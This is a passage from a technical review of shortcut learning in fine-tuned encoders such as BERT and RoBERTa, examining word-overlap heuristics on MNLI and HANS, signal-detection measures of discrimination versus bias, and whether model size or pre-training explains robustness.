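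A model may be able to leave its basin despite the barriers, since training does not have to follow a straight line. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between models in the two MNLI basins along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant. However, the models along these paths did poorly on HANS, and the MNLI loss would not steer a model along such a path.

### Whether trapped runs conflict with fading shortcuts

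Bandel and colleagues found that BERT-base's heuristic gap dropped sharply, but this does not rule out trapping, because a median of six runs can drop even if a small minority of runs keep the shortcut.

If 12 percent of BERT-base runs get stuck, as the MNLI clusters might suggest, the chance that at least one of six runs gets stuck is 1 − 0.88⁶, or about 54 percent. The median depends on the third and fourth runs in order of score, so a stuck run would be one of them only if at least three of the six were stuck, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening. Bandel and colleagues could therefore easily have had a stuck run without any sign of it in their tables.

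Tu and colleagues report averages of five runs, which have a similar limit. One run stuck at 10 percent would lower the average, but a reader could not tell this from a slightly smaller improvement in all five.

The evidence for trapping may come from runs that ended too early. In Tu and colleagues' 20-epoch runs, average HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth epoch, so a model that still relies on word overlap after three epochs may give it up with further training. Borderline models drift toward the larger cluster, which fits this possibility.

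Lai and colleagues found that a large share of easy questions hinders the learning of harder skills. This gives some reason to expect lasting effects, but the finding concerns the makeup of the training data, not the seed. HANS scores can also fluctuate between checkpoints, so one low score at the end of a run does not show that the run scored low throughout.

To settle whether runs are trapped in the overlap basin or just slow to leave it, an experiment would fine-tune BERT-base on MNLI with about 100 seeds for 10 to 20 epochs and record each run's accuracy on both halves of HANS after every epoch. If the clusters are the same size as before, about 12 runs should begin in that basin. If they are trapped, most should stay near 10 percent on the inconsistent pairs while the others improve; if they are slow, they should catch up.

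The learning rate would need a separate test, since a longer schedule also keeps the updates large for longer. McCoy and colleagues released the weights of their 100 models, so researchers could resume training the 12 models in the overlap cluster with a higher learning rate. Training several copies of each, with the data in different orders, would show whether escape depends on chance. Publishing the six separate scores behind each of Bandel and colleagues' medians would be a much easier first step.

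### Whether early training leaves a lasting mark

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that early events can determine which basin a network reaches, but provides less evidence about whether a shortcut persists. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training from random weights, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies into different basins, but the same change had much less effect later.

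Pre-trained networks were far more stable, though stability varied greatly between tasks. More pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. This complicates Juneja and colleagues' suggestion, based on RoBERTa's lack of clusters, that longer pre-training might remove BERT's competing basins.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two common conditions for a straight line without a barrier between separately trained networks: a shared early stretch of training, and a reordering of one network's neurons to match the other's. BERT runs with different seeds share their pre-training but not their first fine-tuning steps. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would better align their models and found none, so mismatched neurons probably don't explain the barriers.

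Two encoders can also give different answers without a large barrier between them. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of ways to merge fine-tuned encoders, compared two runs of the same training procedure. The accuracy barrier between them was 0.7 points, but they disagreed on 8.3 percent of decisions. The halfway mixture disagreed with each of them on less than 5 percent, so behavior changed gradually along the line between them. Two runs are too few to rule out a rare basin. If 12 percent of runs landed in one, two random runs would share a basin 79 percent of the time.

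Other recent work traces lasting differences to pre-training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models that differed only in their pre-training seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. If fine-tuning works the same way, small encoders should show the most lasting differences between seeds, but the study did not test this.

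Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between lines connecting cities. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did. The models' pre-training losses were within 5 percent of each other, but their test accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

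Yang and Park fine-tuned seven models with 14 seeds each and found that the seed made a large difference only for models near the threshold between failure and success. This resembles the QQP result, in which the models that changed clusters were near the boundary.

Yang and Park also tested what causes the difference. Two poor models improved to 28 and 27 percent when the researchers trained their internal vectors to resemble those of a good model. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left them near 7 percent. In this artificial task, then, the vectors from pre-training largely determined what fine-tuning could achieve. The same may be true of the differences between pre-training seeds on HANS, although the artificial task involved no shortcut.

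A study of images shows how quickly later training can erase an early advantage. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added textures to photos of ten kinds of object. During early training, they controlled how often the texture matched the object. They then continued training on images where the texture was a highly reliable cue, and tested the networks on images where texture and object conflicted. The table gives averages over two network designs and three seeds.

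| Early match between texture and object | Conflict accuracy before shortcut-rich training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (no better than chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 75 percent | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

Networks that first trained with an uninformative texture relied on the texture much less, but one epoch of shortcut-rich training removed most of that advantage. By the end of training, all the networks followed the texture every time.

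The advantage lasted longer in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. After one epoch of shortcut-rich training, a small network that had started with a 25 percent match still got 63.3 percent of the conflicting images right, compared with 12.5 percent for one that had started with a 75 percent match.

The loss of this advantage agrees with Utama and colleagues' result for paraphrases, where a BERT model protected from shortcuts early in training learned them once the protection ended. It also fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a shortcut that is always right inevitably dominates in their simple network. Early training had no lasting effect in these cases because the shortcut worked so well on the later data.

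The trapping claim concerns the opposite change, in which a network relies on a shortcut early and later stops using it. Park and colleagues did not move networks from a reliable texture to an unreliable one. MNLI and QQP fall between those two cases, because the overlap heuristic is usually right throughout training but the data include a few counterexamples. It is still unknown whether those few counterexamples can eventually lead every run to give up the heuristic.

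## Whether a smaller heuristic gap means less reliance on the shortcut

A model's heuristic gap can fall because the model learns to tell entailments from other pairs, or because it answers "entailment" less often whatever the sentences mean. Only the first change makes the model better at the task, but Bandel and colleagues take a falling gap as a sign that the model is abandoning word overlap.

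### Two ways to close the gap

Let H be the share of HANS's entailment pairs that a model labels "entailment," and F the share of non-entailment pairs that it also labels "entailment." Its accuracy is H on the heuristic-consistent pairs and 1 − F on the inconsistent ones, so:

heuristic gap = H − (1 − F) = H + F − 1

mean accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

The gap depends on the sum of the two rates, and accuracy on their difference. Half of the pairs are entailments, so the sum is twice the model's overall share of "entailment" answers. A model that answered "entailment" at random 59 percent of the time, regardless of the sentences, would have a gap of 18 points and an accuracy of 50 percent.

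BERT-base came close to this. Its share of "entailment" answers fell from 97 to 59 percent between the first and sixth epochs, which accounts for the 75-point drop in its gap, while its mean accuracy barely changed. The same was true of BERT-mini. Its scores may have been mixed up with BERT-medium's, but this makes no difference here because all four of their mean accuracies lie between 49 and 52.3 percent. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base became much more accurate.

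### Separating discrimination from bias

Mean accuracy is not a clean measure of discrimination either, because a strong lean toward one answer can hide what a model is able to tell apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates the two. It assumes that an observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

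d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The hit rate H is the proportion of entailment pairs that the model labels "entailment," and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of non-entailment pairs that it labels "entailment." The sensitivity index d′ is zero if the model cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, and it is negative when the model leans toward "entailment."

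For BERT-base, d′ is 1.927 − 1.799 = 0.128 after one epoch and 0.306 − 0.164 = 0.142 after six. The table gives the same calculation for other models. All its figures are calculated from the accuracies Bandel and colleagues published, and their paper doesn't report d′ or c.

| Model | "Entailment" answers | Mean accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 96 → 64% | 49.5 → 49.5% | −0.1 → 0.0 | −1.7 → −0.4 |
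| BERT-base | 97 → 59% | 50.5 → 52.8% | 0.13 → 0.14 | −1.9 → −0.2 |
| BERT-large | 82 → 57% | 59.4 → 75.3% | 0.75 → 1.4 | −1.0 → −0.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 95 → 61% | 54.6 → 87.4% | 1.2 → 2.8 | −1.9 → −0.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59 → 54% | 90.6 → 96.0% | 3.8 → 4.1 | −1.0 → −0.6 |

For comparison, the crowdworkers McCoy and colleagues tested had a d′ of about 1.4 on HANS overall, with almost no bias toward either label. Three linguists averaged 97 percent accuracy, which requires a d′ of at least 3.8.

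Mean accuracy can hide a model's ability to tell pairs apart. After one epoch, RoBERTa-base scored barely above chance because it leaned toward "entailment", but its d′ of 1.2 would give about 73 percent accuracy with a neutral threshold.

Most of the fall in the gap comes from the change in threshold, even in models that improved. If only BERT-large's threshold had changed and its d′ had stayed at 0.75, its gap would have fallen from 63.5 to about 17 points, close to the 14.6 that Bandel and colleagues observed. If only its d′ had risen, the gap would still have been about 56 points.

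The gap can therefore rank models in the wrong order. In the 100 BERT-base runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, the average gap was 68 points, but the average accuracies (about 96 and 28 percent) correspond to a d′ of about 1.2. Bandel and colleagues' BERT-base had a much smaller final gap, 18.5 points, but almost no ability to discriminate. Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT-base had a gap of 65 points on all of HANS, which looks discouraging, but its d′ of about 1.5 looks fairly good.

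The same calculation removes two apparent exceptions to the size trend on PAWS-QQP. After one epoch, ELECTRA-large had a slightly wider gap than ELECTRA-base, but its d′ was about 1.4, compared with 0.3. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large had a slightly wider gap than RoBERTa-base, but its d′ was 0.9, compared with 0.5, although that difference is less certain because the test has so few paraphrases. Longer training looks less helpful for ELECTRA-large when measured by d′ than by the gap, which fell by 23 points over the last five epochs while d′ went from 1.4 to 1.3.

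### How far to trust these figures

The values of d′ are approximate, because each accuracy is a median over six runs and the two medians may come from different runs. Values near 4 are also sensitive to a few errors. RoBERTa-large got about 10 of the 5,000 consistent pairs wrong after one epoch, and 15 more errors would have lowered its d′ by 0.3, which is as much as further training raised it.

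The formula also assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of pair. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three text generators answering factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The spread for wrong answers was 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for right ones, while a typical ratio in human memory experiments is about 0.8. If the ratio were 0.8 on HANS, an adjusted version of d′ would still rise for the two better models, from 0.96 to 1.45 for BERT-large and from 1.6 to 2.9 for RoBERTa-base. BERT-base would still end up discriminating poorly, with its adjusted d′ falling from 0.54 to 0.19.

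A better calculation would use the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen entailment pair gets a higher "entailment" probability than a randomly chosen non-entailment pair. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognize AI-written text, converts the AUC into a sensitivity index with the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC). The study also checks the theory by varying factors that should shift only the bias, such as the order of the answer options. Fine-tuned encoders output a probability for every label, so anyone with the saved checkpoints could compute the AUC for each epoch.

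### Why a change in bias may still matter

Defenders of the gap can reasonably reply that a rule based only on word overlap treats every pair in the overlap part of HANS alike, because all of them have complete overlap. The rule can therefore influence the model only through a general lean toward "entailment", and relying on the rule less should weaken that lean. On this view, BERT-base did change its strategy when it stopped giving the same answer to nearly every pair, even though it had not learned a better strategy.

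BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples supports this reply, since it rose slightly, from 83.8 to 84.5 percent. About a third of those examples are entailments, so accuracy would probably have fallen if the model had become less likely to answer "entailment" in general. The change must be specific to something about HANS sentences, but not necessarily to their word overlap. For instance, the model might have become less likely to answer "entailment" for short, odd sentences about doctors and lawyers. Rewording the same pairs to share fewer words would help separate these explanations.

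BERT-base can also learn to discriminate when trained for longer. Tu and colleagues' 75.8 percent on the overlap part requires a d′ of at least 1.4, ten times the value calculated for Bandel and colleagues' model. A model might therefore drop the blanket rule first and learn to discriminate later. Not all models follow this order, though, because those from McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs had learned to discriminate to some extent while still leaning strongly toward "entailment."

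### What HANS can and cannot show

The 5,000 inconsistent overlap pairs in HANS are variations on five sentence types, so a model that switched its answer on one type would gain 20 points. BERT-base's rise from 3.6 to 43.5 percent could therefore mean a modest improvement on all five types or near-complete success on two. BERT's accuracy varied widely by type in the original 2019 tests, where it got 39 percent of the conjunction examples right and none of the examples that swap subject and object. A high d′ may likewise come from rules about particular sentence types.

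There is some evidence that HANS measures more than familiarity with its templates. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, then tested the model on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the reverse. HANS contains no comparisons, yet the added examples improved accuracy greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. They suspect that length mattered because most HANS sentences are short. But Tu and colleagues warn that results on such partly hand-built sets may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar data.

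Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" also hides which of the two a model chose. For example, the premise may be "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge." The actor may have helped the judge too, which supports "neutral," but the premise suggests that the actor did not, which supports "contradiction." Accepting both answers is fair, but it gives full credit to a model that answers "neutral" whenever a sentence looks strange. Bandel and colleagues do not report which label replaced "entailment" in BERT-base's answers. If it was "neutral" in both halves of the test, that would suggest uncertainty more than a new grasp of word order.

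Merging could also affect the threshold for an "entailment" answer. If a model gives "entailment" a probability of 45 percent, "neutral" 30 and "contradiction" 25, its answer counts as "entailment," although the other two labels total 55 percent. McCoy and colleagues tried adding the probabilities of those two labels and found little difference, because their models nearly always gave one label a probability above 50 percent. Merged labels remain in use, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applied them to a fine-tuned Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters.

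### Looking inside the model

Probing tests whether a model's internal vectors contain information about a cue. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) froze BERT models and trained a linear classifier, the probe, to predict from the models' summary vectors whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. The probe was right 60 percent of the time for a BERT with random weights, 77 percent for a pre-trained BERT and 89 percent for one fine-tuned on MNLI.

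They then probed models trained with methods meant to suppress shortcuts. These models got 53 to 75 percent of the inconsistent overlap pairs in HANS right, compared with 39 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But the probe's accuracy was also higher, at 91 to 94 percent. A second measure, compression, takes into account how easily the probe learns. Recording the overlap labels of 18,542 training pairs takes 18,542 bits without the vectors, about 5,800 bits with the ordinary model's vectors (a compression of 3.2), and about 3,800 with those of the most compressible model (a compression of 4.9).

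A model can therefore improve on HANS while its vectors carry more information about overlap. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the model may need to detect overlap to handle such pairs correctly. Probing can also detect information that the model doesn't use. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found this increase for every method it tested except the one it introduced. Both studies compared training methods, so they do not show how overlap information changes over more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

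Attribution methods, such as the integrated gradients that Du and colleagues used, come closer to measuring reliance on a shortcut, but they suit single-word cues like "never" better than word overlap. A high score for "doctor" could come from the word appearing twice or from the model's use of what the doctor did.

### Changing the cue and watching the answer

Counterfactual pairs directly test whether a model uses a shortcut. Researchers edit an example to remove the cue, keep the correct answer the same and check whether the prediction changes. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of susceptibility to misinformation, reports the flip rate for these pairs (the share of predicted labels that change) and the average change in the probability of the original label.

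Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to make such edits to MNLI examples and a second model to check that the answer stayed the same. When they reworded entailment pairs to share fewer words, the probability of "entailment" fell an average of 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how they defined overlap. The fall was almost as statistically clear in RoBERTa-base as in BERT-base, although RoBERTa-base scored 74.5 percent on HANS and BERT-base only 52.4 percent. Evidently, a model can do well on HANS and still be influenced by overlap in ordinary examples.

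Edits can also suggest that a model relies little on a suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava first checked whether the models favored the label associated with a cue on examples where that label was wrong, a comparison similar to the heuristic gap. All ten cues passed this check for both models, including the four that the edits did not confirm for RoBERTa, so a model's errors can line up with a cue it barely uses. However, some of the unconfirmed cues had few edited examples, and the test could have missed small effects.

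The size of the overlap effect is uncertain because rewording changes more than overlap. A paraphrase may be harder to match with the premise even for a model that uses no shortcut. A human reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 edited MNLI pairs had not clearly kept their original label, usually because they had drifted toward "neutral." If one entailment in ten became neutral, even a perfect model's average "entailment" probability would fall by up to 10 points. Ravuru and Srivastava regard the five cases as borderline, and all five pass under a more lenient reading. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines predictions over several edits to cancel a shortcut, a method that also requires accurate edits and knowing the shortcut in advance.

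Another option is to split natural test data instead of editing it. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) divided SQuAD's held-out questions by whether a given shortcut could solve them and measured the relative drop in accuracy when it could not. A model that marks an answer in a passage has no equivalent of always answering "entailment," so this measure avoids the response-bias problem, though the questions the shortcut cannot solve may be harder for other reasons. They also ranked models by this drop and by accuracy on five outside datasets. For the shortcut based on shared words, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.11 to 0.58, so a good score on another dataset is weak evidence that a model does not rely on that shortcut.

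Counterfactual edits may be most useful for studying whether longer training makes a model give up the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava tested only finished models, but researchers could run the same edited pairs through every training checkpoint, so that any flaws in the edits would be the same each time. A steady decline in the effect of removing overlap would then be better evidence than a falling gap on HANS that the model is giving up the shortcut.

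## Whether model size or pre-training explains the advantage of larger models

Larger encoders usually rely less on word overlap after fine-tuning, and there are three plausible reasons. A larger model has more weights to adjust during fine-tuning, which may let it learn a harder rule. Pre-training may also give it better features, so that it is easier to tell from its vectors who did what to whom. Or it may have been pre-trained on more text, because developers often give their larger models more data.

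Extra pre-training text cannot be the whole explanation, because Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base and BERT-large on the same text, and the large model still did much better on HANS. But BERT-large is bigger during both pre-training and fine-tuning, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size in pre-training from its effect in fine-tuning. If the advantage comes from pre-training, a small encoder with better pre-training could do as well as a large one.

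### Whether small encoders lack capacity

BERT-base is large enough to learn a better rule than the one it usually learns from MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned it on MNLI while combining its predictions with those of a simpler model that used known shortcuts, so BERT gained little from learning the same shortcuts. Its size and pre-trained weights were the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 9.5 to 54.3 percent, and accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 52.4 to 63.8 percent, though the result varied widely between runs. Accuracy on MNLI fell by less than a point.

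The number of stored weights is also a poor predictor of performance on HANS. ALBERT-large, whose layers share their weights, has 17 million parameters, a twentieth as many as BERT-large. When Bhargava and colleagues used a standard software library, ALBERT-large scored 70.6 percent on HANS and BERT-large scored 72.0 percent, but with their own code BERT-large led by seven points. Depth and width may therefore matter more than the number of separate weights, although ALBERT's pre-training also differed from BERT's.

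### Training only a small part of the model

Adapters limit what fine-tuning can change. They are small networks inserted into each layer of an encoder, and fine-tuning adjusts them while leaving the pre-trained weights unchanged. Bhargava and colleagues compared adapters with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on HANS, where chance is 50%.

| Model | All weights trained | Only adapters trained |
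|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| BERT-large | 72.0 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.0 | 75.9 |

RoBERTa-large did better with only its adapters trained than RoBERTa-base did with all its weights trained. Given the adapter size Bhargava and colleagues report, RoBERTa-large's adapters have roughly 3 to 6 million weights, while RoBERTa-base has 125 million. The larger model's advantage must therefore come largely from what the frozen network already computes, since it does not require more adjustable weights during fine-tuning.

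The other rows show that how freely training can change the encoder also matters. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base each lost about 15 points when only their adapters were trained, although their MNLI accuracy fell by only about one point. Each adapter score comes from a single run, so small differences between these scores mean little.

### The perplexity experiment

Bandel and colleagues looked for an advantage that larger models have before fine-tuning begins. They suspected that larger encoders learn more from the rare parts of their pre-training text, and that this ability later helps them learn from rare counterexamples.

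The researchers took 3,000 sentences from the 1,000 newest articles in a June 2022 copy of Wikipedia, which could not have been in the models' pre-training data. Three sizes of the text generator GPT-2 assigned each sentence a probability, and the researchers averaged the three probabilities. They called the top fifth of the sentences (600) probable and the bottom fifth (600) improbable.

They then measured each encoder's perplexity on both groups. For an encoder, this means hiding one word at a time and checking how much probability the model gives to the hidden word:

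perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words in the sentence and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i. The paper's formula omits the minus sign and the division by n, apparently by mistake. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely words. The lowest possible perplexity is 1.

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
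|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

From base to large, perplexity on probable sentences fell by 4 percent for BERT and 8 percent for RoBERTa. On improbable sentences, it fell by 15 percent for BERT and 33 percent for RoBERTa. Bandel and colleagues take this as evidence that the advantage of larger models comes from pre-training, and suggest that larger models can memorize more unusual text.

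The contrast between probable and improbable sentences depends partly on the scale used. Perplexity on probable sentences was already close to its minimum, so it had little room to fall. Pre-training minimizes the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale BERT improved by about 4 percent on probable sentences and 7 percent on improbable ones, while RoBERTa improved by 10 and 15 percent. The contrast is also missing among the smallest models, where perplexity fell by almost 60 percent on both groups from BERT-tiny to BERT-mini.

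Improbable sentences also differ from counterexamples. "I don't care" is an ordinary sentence, but as a premise for "I care," it becomes a counterexample because the label contradicts the overlap heuristic. A model could be good at predicting rare names in new Wikipedia articles without being any better at learning from such pairs.

The link looks weaker still when the two families are compared. RoBERTa-base had a higher perplexity on improbable sentences than BERT-base (14.1 against 11.2), but after six epochs it was far more accurate on the overlap part of HANS. The models split text into different units, so their raw perplexities are not strictly comparable, and Bandel and colleagues suggest in a footnote that RoBERTa has the better perplexity in a proper comparison. Without comparable scores, though, the table cannot support the link between families either.

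Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause, because extra parameters could independently improve both the prediction of rare text and the learning of counterexamples. The proposed explanation, a greater capacity to memorize, is itself an effect of size. The experiment shows that large encoders differ from small ones before fine-tuning, but not that this difference makes them rely less on word overlap.

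### Models of equal size with different pre-training

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have nearly the same architecture and number of parameters, so a large difference between them must come mostly from pre-training. In experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base on HANS by 9 or 19 points, depending on the training software. It also matched BERT-large, which has almost three times as many parameters, so better pre-training can apparently improve performance on HANS as much as a large increase in size.

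Bhargava and colleagues also tested what the two base models do when they are unsure. They took MNLI training examples on which each model had low confidence and inserted, replaced, swapped or deleted characters in 30 percent of the content words. Accuracy on entailments rose by 18 to 36 points for BERT and 12 to 20 points for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell. Noise alone should have lowered accuracy about equally for all three labels, so the changes pushed both models toward "entailment."

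This happened even though the damage reduced the number of matching words. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the models still detected the remaining overlap and relied on it when they could no longer detect anything subtler. RoBERTa's better pre-training seems to have weakened this tendency without removing it. However, the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of low-confidence examples.

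RoBERTa's pre-training differed from BERT's in the amount of text, the length of training and the objective, so it is unclear which of these helped. Juneja and colleagues suggest that it was the longer training. Testing this requires models that differ only in the amount of pre-training.

### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came close to such a test in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They distinguished a model's ability to detect a grammatical feature from its preference for using that feature when a surface cue works equally well. To measure the preference, they built MSGS, a set of 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes.

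Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains an adjective. The surface features include whether the sentence contains "the," how long it is and whether it is in title case. In training, the two features always agree. For example, a model might learn from sentences like these:

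| Stage | Sentence | "-ing" main verb | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class 1 | The cats that eat mice are purring. | Yes | Yes |
| Training, class 0 | Cats that are eating mice purr. | No | No |
| Test, class 1 | Cats that eat mice are purring. | Yes | No |
| Test, class 0 | The cats that are eating mice purr. | No | Yes |

Both rules fit the training sentences perfectly, but they give opposite answers on the test sentences. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its test answers and the linguistic feature. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, −1 means it always followed the surface rule, and 0 means it favored neither. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by memorizing sentence patterns.

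Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned the 13 models 3,471 times across all tasks and learning rates.

Control tasks with only one informative feature showed that most models could detect both grammatical and surface features. The main exceptions were two grammatical features that models trained on fewer than 100 million words often failed to learn. But when grammatical and surface features conflicted, every model trained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa-base favored grammatical features fairly regularly, though it still often relied on surface features.

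The researchers then replaced a small share of the training examples with ones where the surface cue led to the wrong answer. These replacements play the same role as counterexamples in MNLI.

| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Above 1 percent, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 percent |
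| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 percent |
| About 30 billion | Mixed results with none |

In one typical task, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training examples to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to do so reliably. This supports Tu and colleagues' view that pre-training lets an encoder learn from very few counterexamples.

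Model size cannot explain most of this trend, because all the models trained on 10 million words or more have 125 million parameters. Only the ones trained on 1 million words are smaller (45 million). But besides training on more text, the public RoBERTa-base processed roughly thirty times as many sequences as any of the new models, and its text included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

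The results also complicate the argument from perplexity. When the pre-training data grew from 10 million to 100 million words, the best model's perplexity fell from 10.8 to 4.6, but the share of counterexamples needed for the linguistic rule to prevail stayed in the same range. From 100 million to 1 billion words, perplexity fell only to 3.8, yet the required share dropped. The ranges are coarse, but there is no sign in them that better prediction translates directly into a stronger preference for grammar.

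The 30 billion figure is not a precise threshold, since the study included no models pre-trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. BERT, with 3.3 billion, falls in that gap. The preference also depends on the cue. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they had a strong tendency to rely on title case. MSGS has no task about word overlap. Warstadt and colleagues expect features that matter for inference to require even more text, because they combine grammar with meaning and knowledge of the world.

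### How easily a model can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suggest why pre-training changes how many counterexamples a model needs. BERT's vectors contain information about who did what to whom, which is enough to reject many of the wrong entailments in HANS. In their account, BERT still uses word overlap because overlap is easier to extract. A model should need fewer counterexamples as the real feature becomes easier to extract relative to the shortcut.

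They measured this with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the inputs and a model that learns as the labels arrive. If the model learns the feature quickly, it soon predicts most labels and few bits are needed. Relative extractability is then:

MDL(shortcut) / MDL(real feature)

A value above 1 means that the real feature is easier to extract than the shortcut.

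Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network that classified lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the list contained a 2. When the real rule was whether the list contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the rule perfectly when counterexamples made up 0.1 percent of the training data. When the real rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making mistakes even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

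They then fine-tuned pre-trained models to recognize grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 datasets, the real feature was subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was that grammatical sentences begin with certain words, such as "often." For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between that share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for the text-to-text model T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models often learned the real feature without any counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the shortcut.

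These correlations support the pre-training explanation more strongly than the perplexity results do, because they connect specific features to specific behavior. However, Lovering and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. They propose testing for one by first training a model on another task, such as parsing, that makes the real feature easier to extract.

Their measure also doesn't separate two of the three explanations, extra parameters and better pre-training. They computed MDL while training all of the model's weights, so it reflects how fast the model learns a feature during fine-tuning, and either could speed that up. Computing MDL with frozen weights for the base and large versions of one encoder would help distinguish them. If the pre-training explanation is right, word order should become easier to extract relative to overlap as size increases.

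The idea may apply beyond ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar tendency when models learned from rewards instead of labeled examples.

### Evidence that size can increase shortcut use

Adding parameters can also increase errors on the minority groups for which a shortcut fails. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) observed this in simulations and on two image datasets in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. When models were already larger than they needed to be to fit every training example, increasing their size further raised these errors while improving average test accuracy.

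Their explanation is that training favors solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. A very large model can follow the shortcut on most examples and memorize the few exceptions. It then gets all the training examples right but still gets new exceptions wrong. A smaller model can't memorize all the exceptions, so it is more likely to learn the real feature. Whether this happens depends on how rare the exceptions are and how clean a signal the shortcut provides.

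It is unclear how far this applies to fine-tuned encoders. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that the harm from extra parameters appeared when training gave minority groups more weight, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weights all examples equally. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT learned MNLI's high-overlap counterexamples slowly, so a run of three or six epochs may end before it has memorized them. What it did learn carried over to new pairs.

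Sagawa and colleagues found that removing some majority examples worked better than giving minority examples more weight. Bhargava and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in text. When they trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI examples that were hard for it, about a quarter of the training data was enough for good results on both MNLI and HANS. Adding another 13 percent, which included more examples that fit the shortcuts, destroyed its performance on HANS. They could not find such a subset for BERT-base. A large pre-trained encoder can therefore still return to a shortcut, although RoBERTa-large also does well on HANS after ordinary training on all of MNLI.

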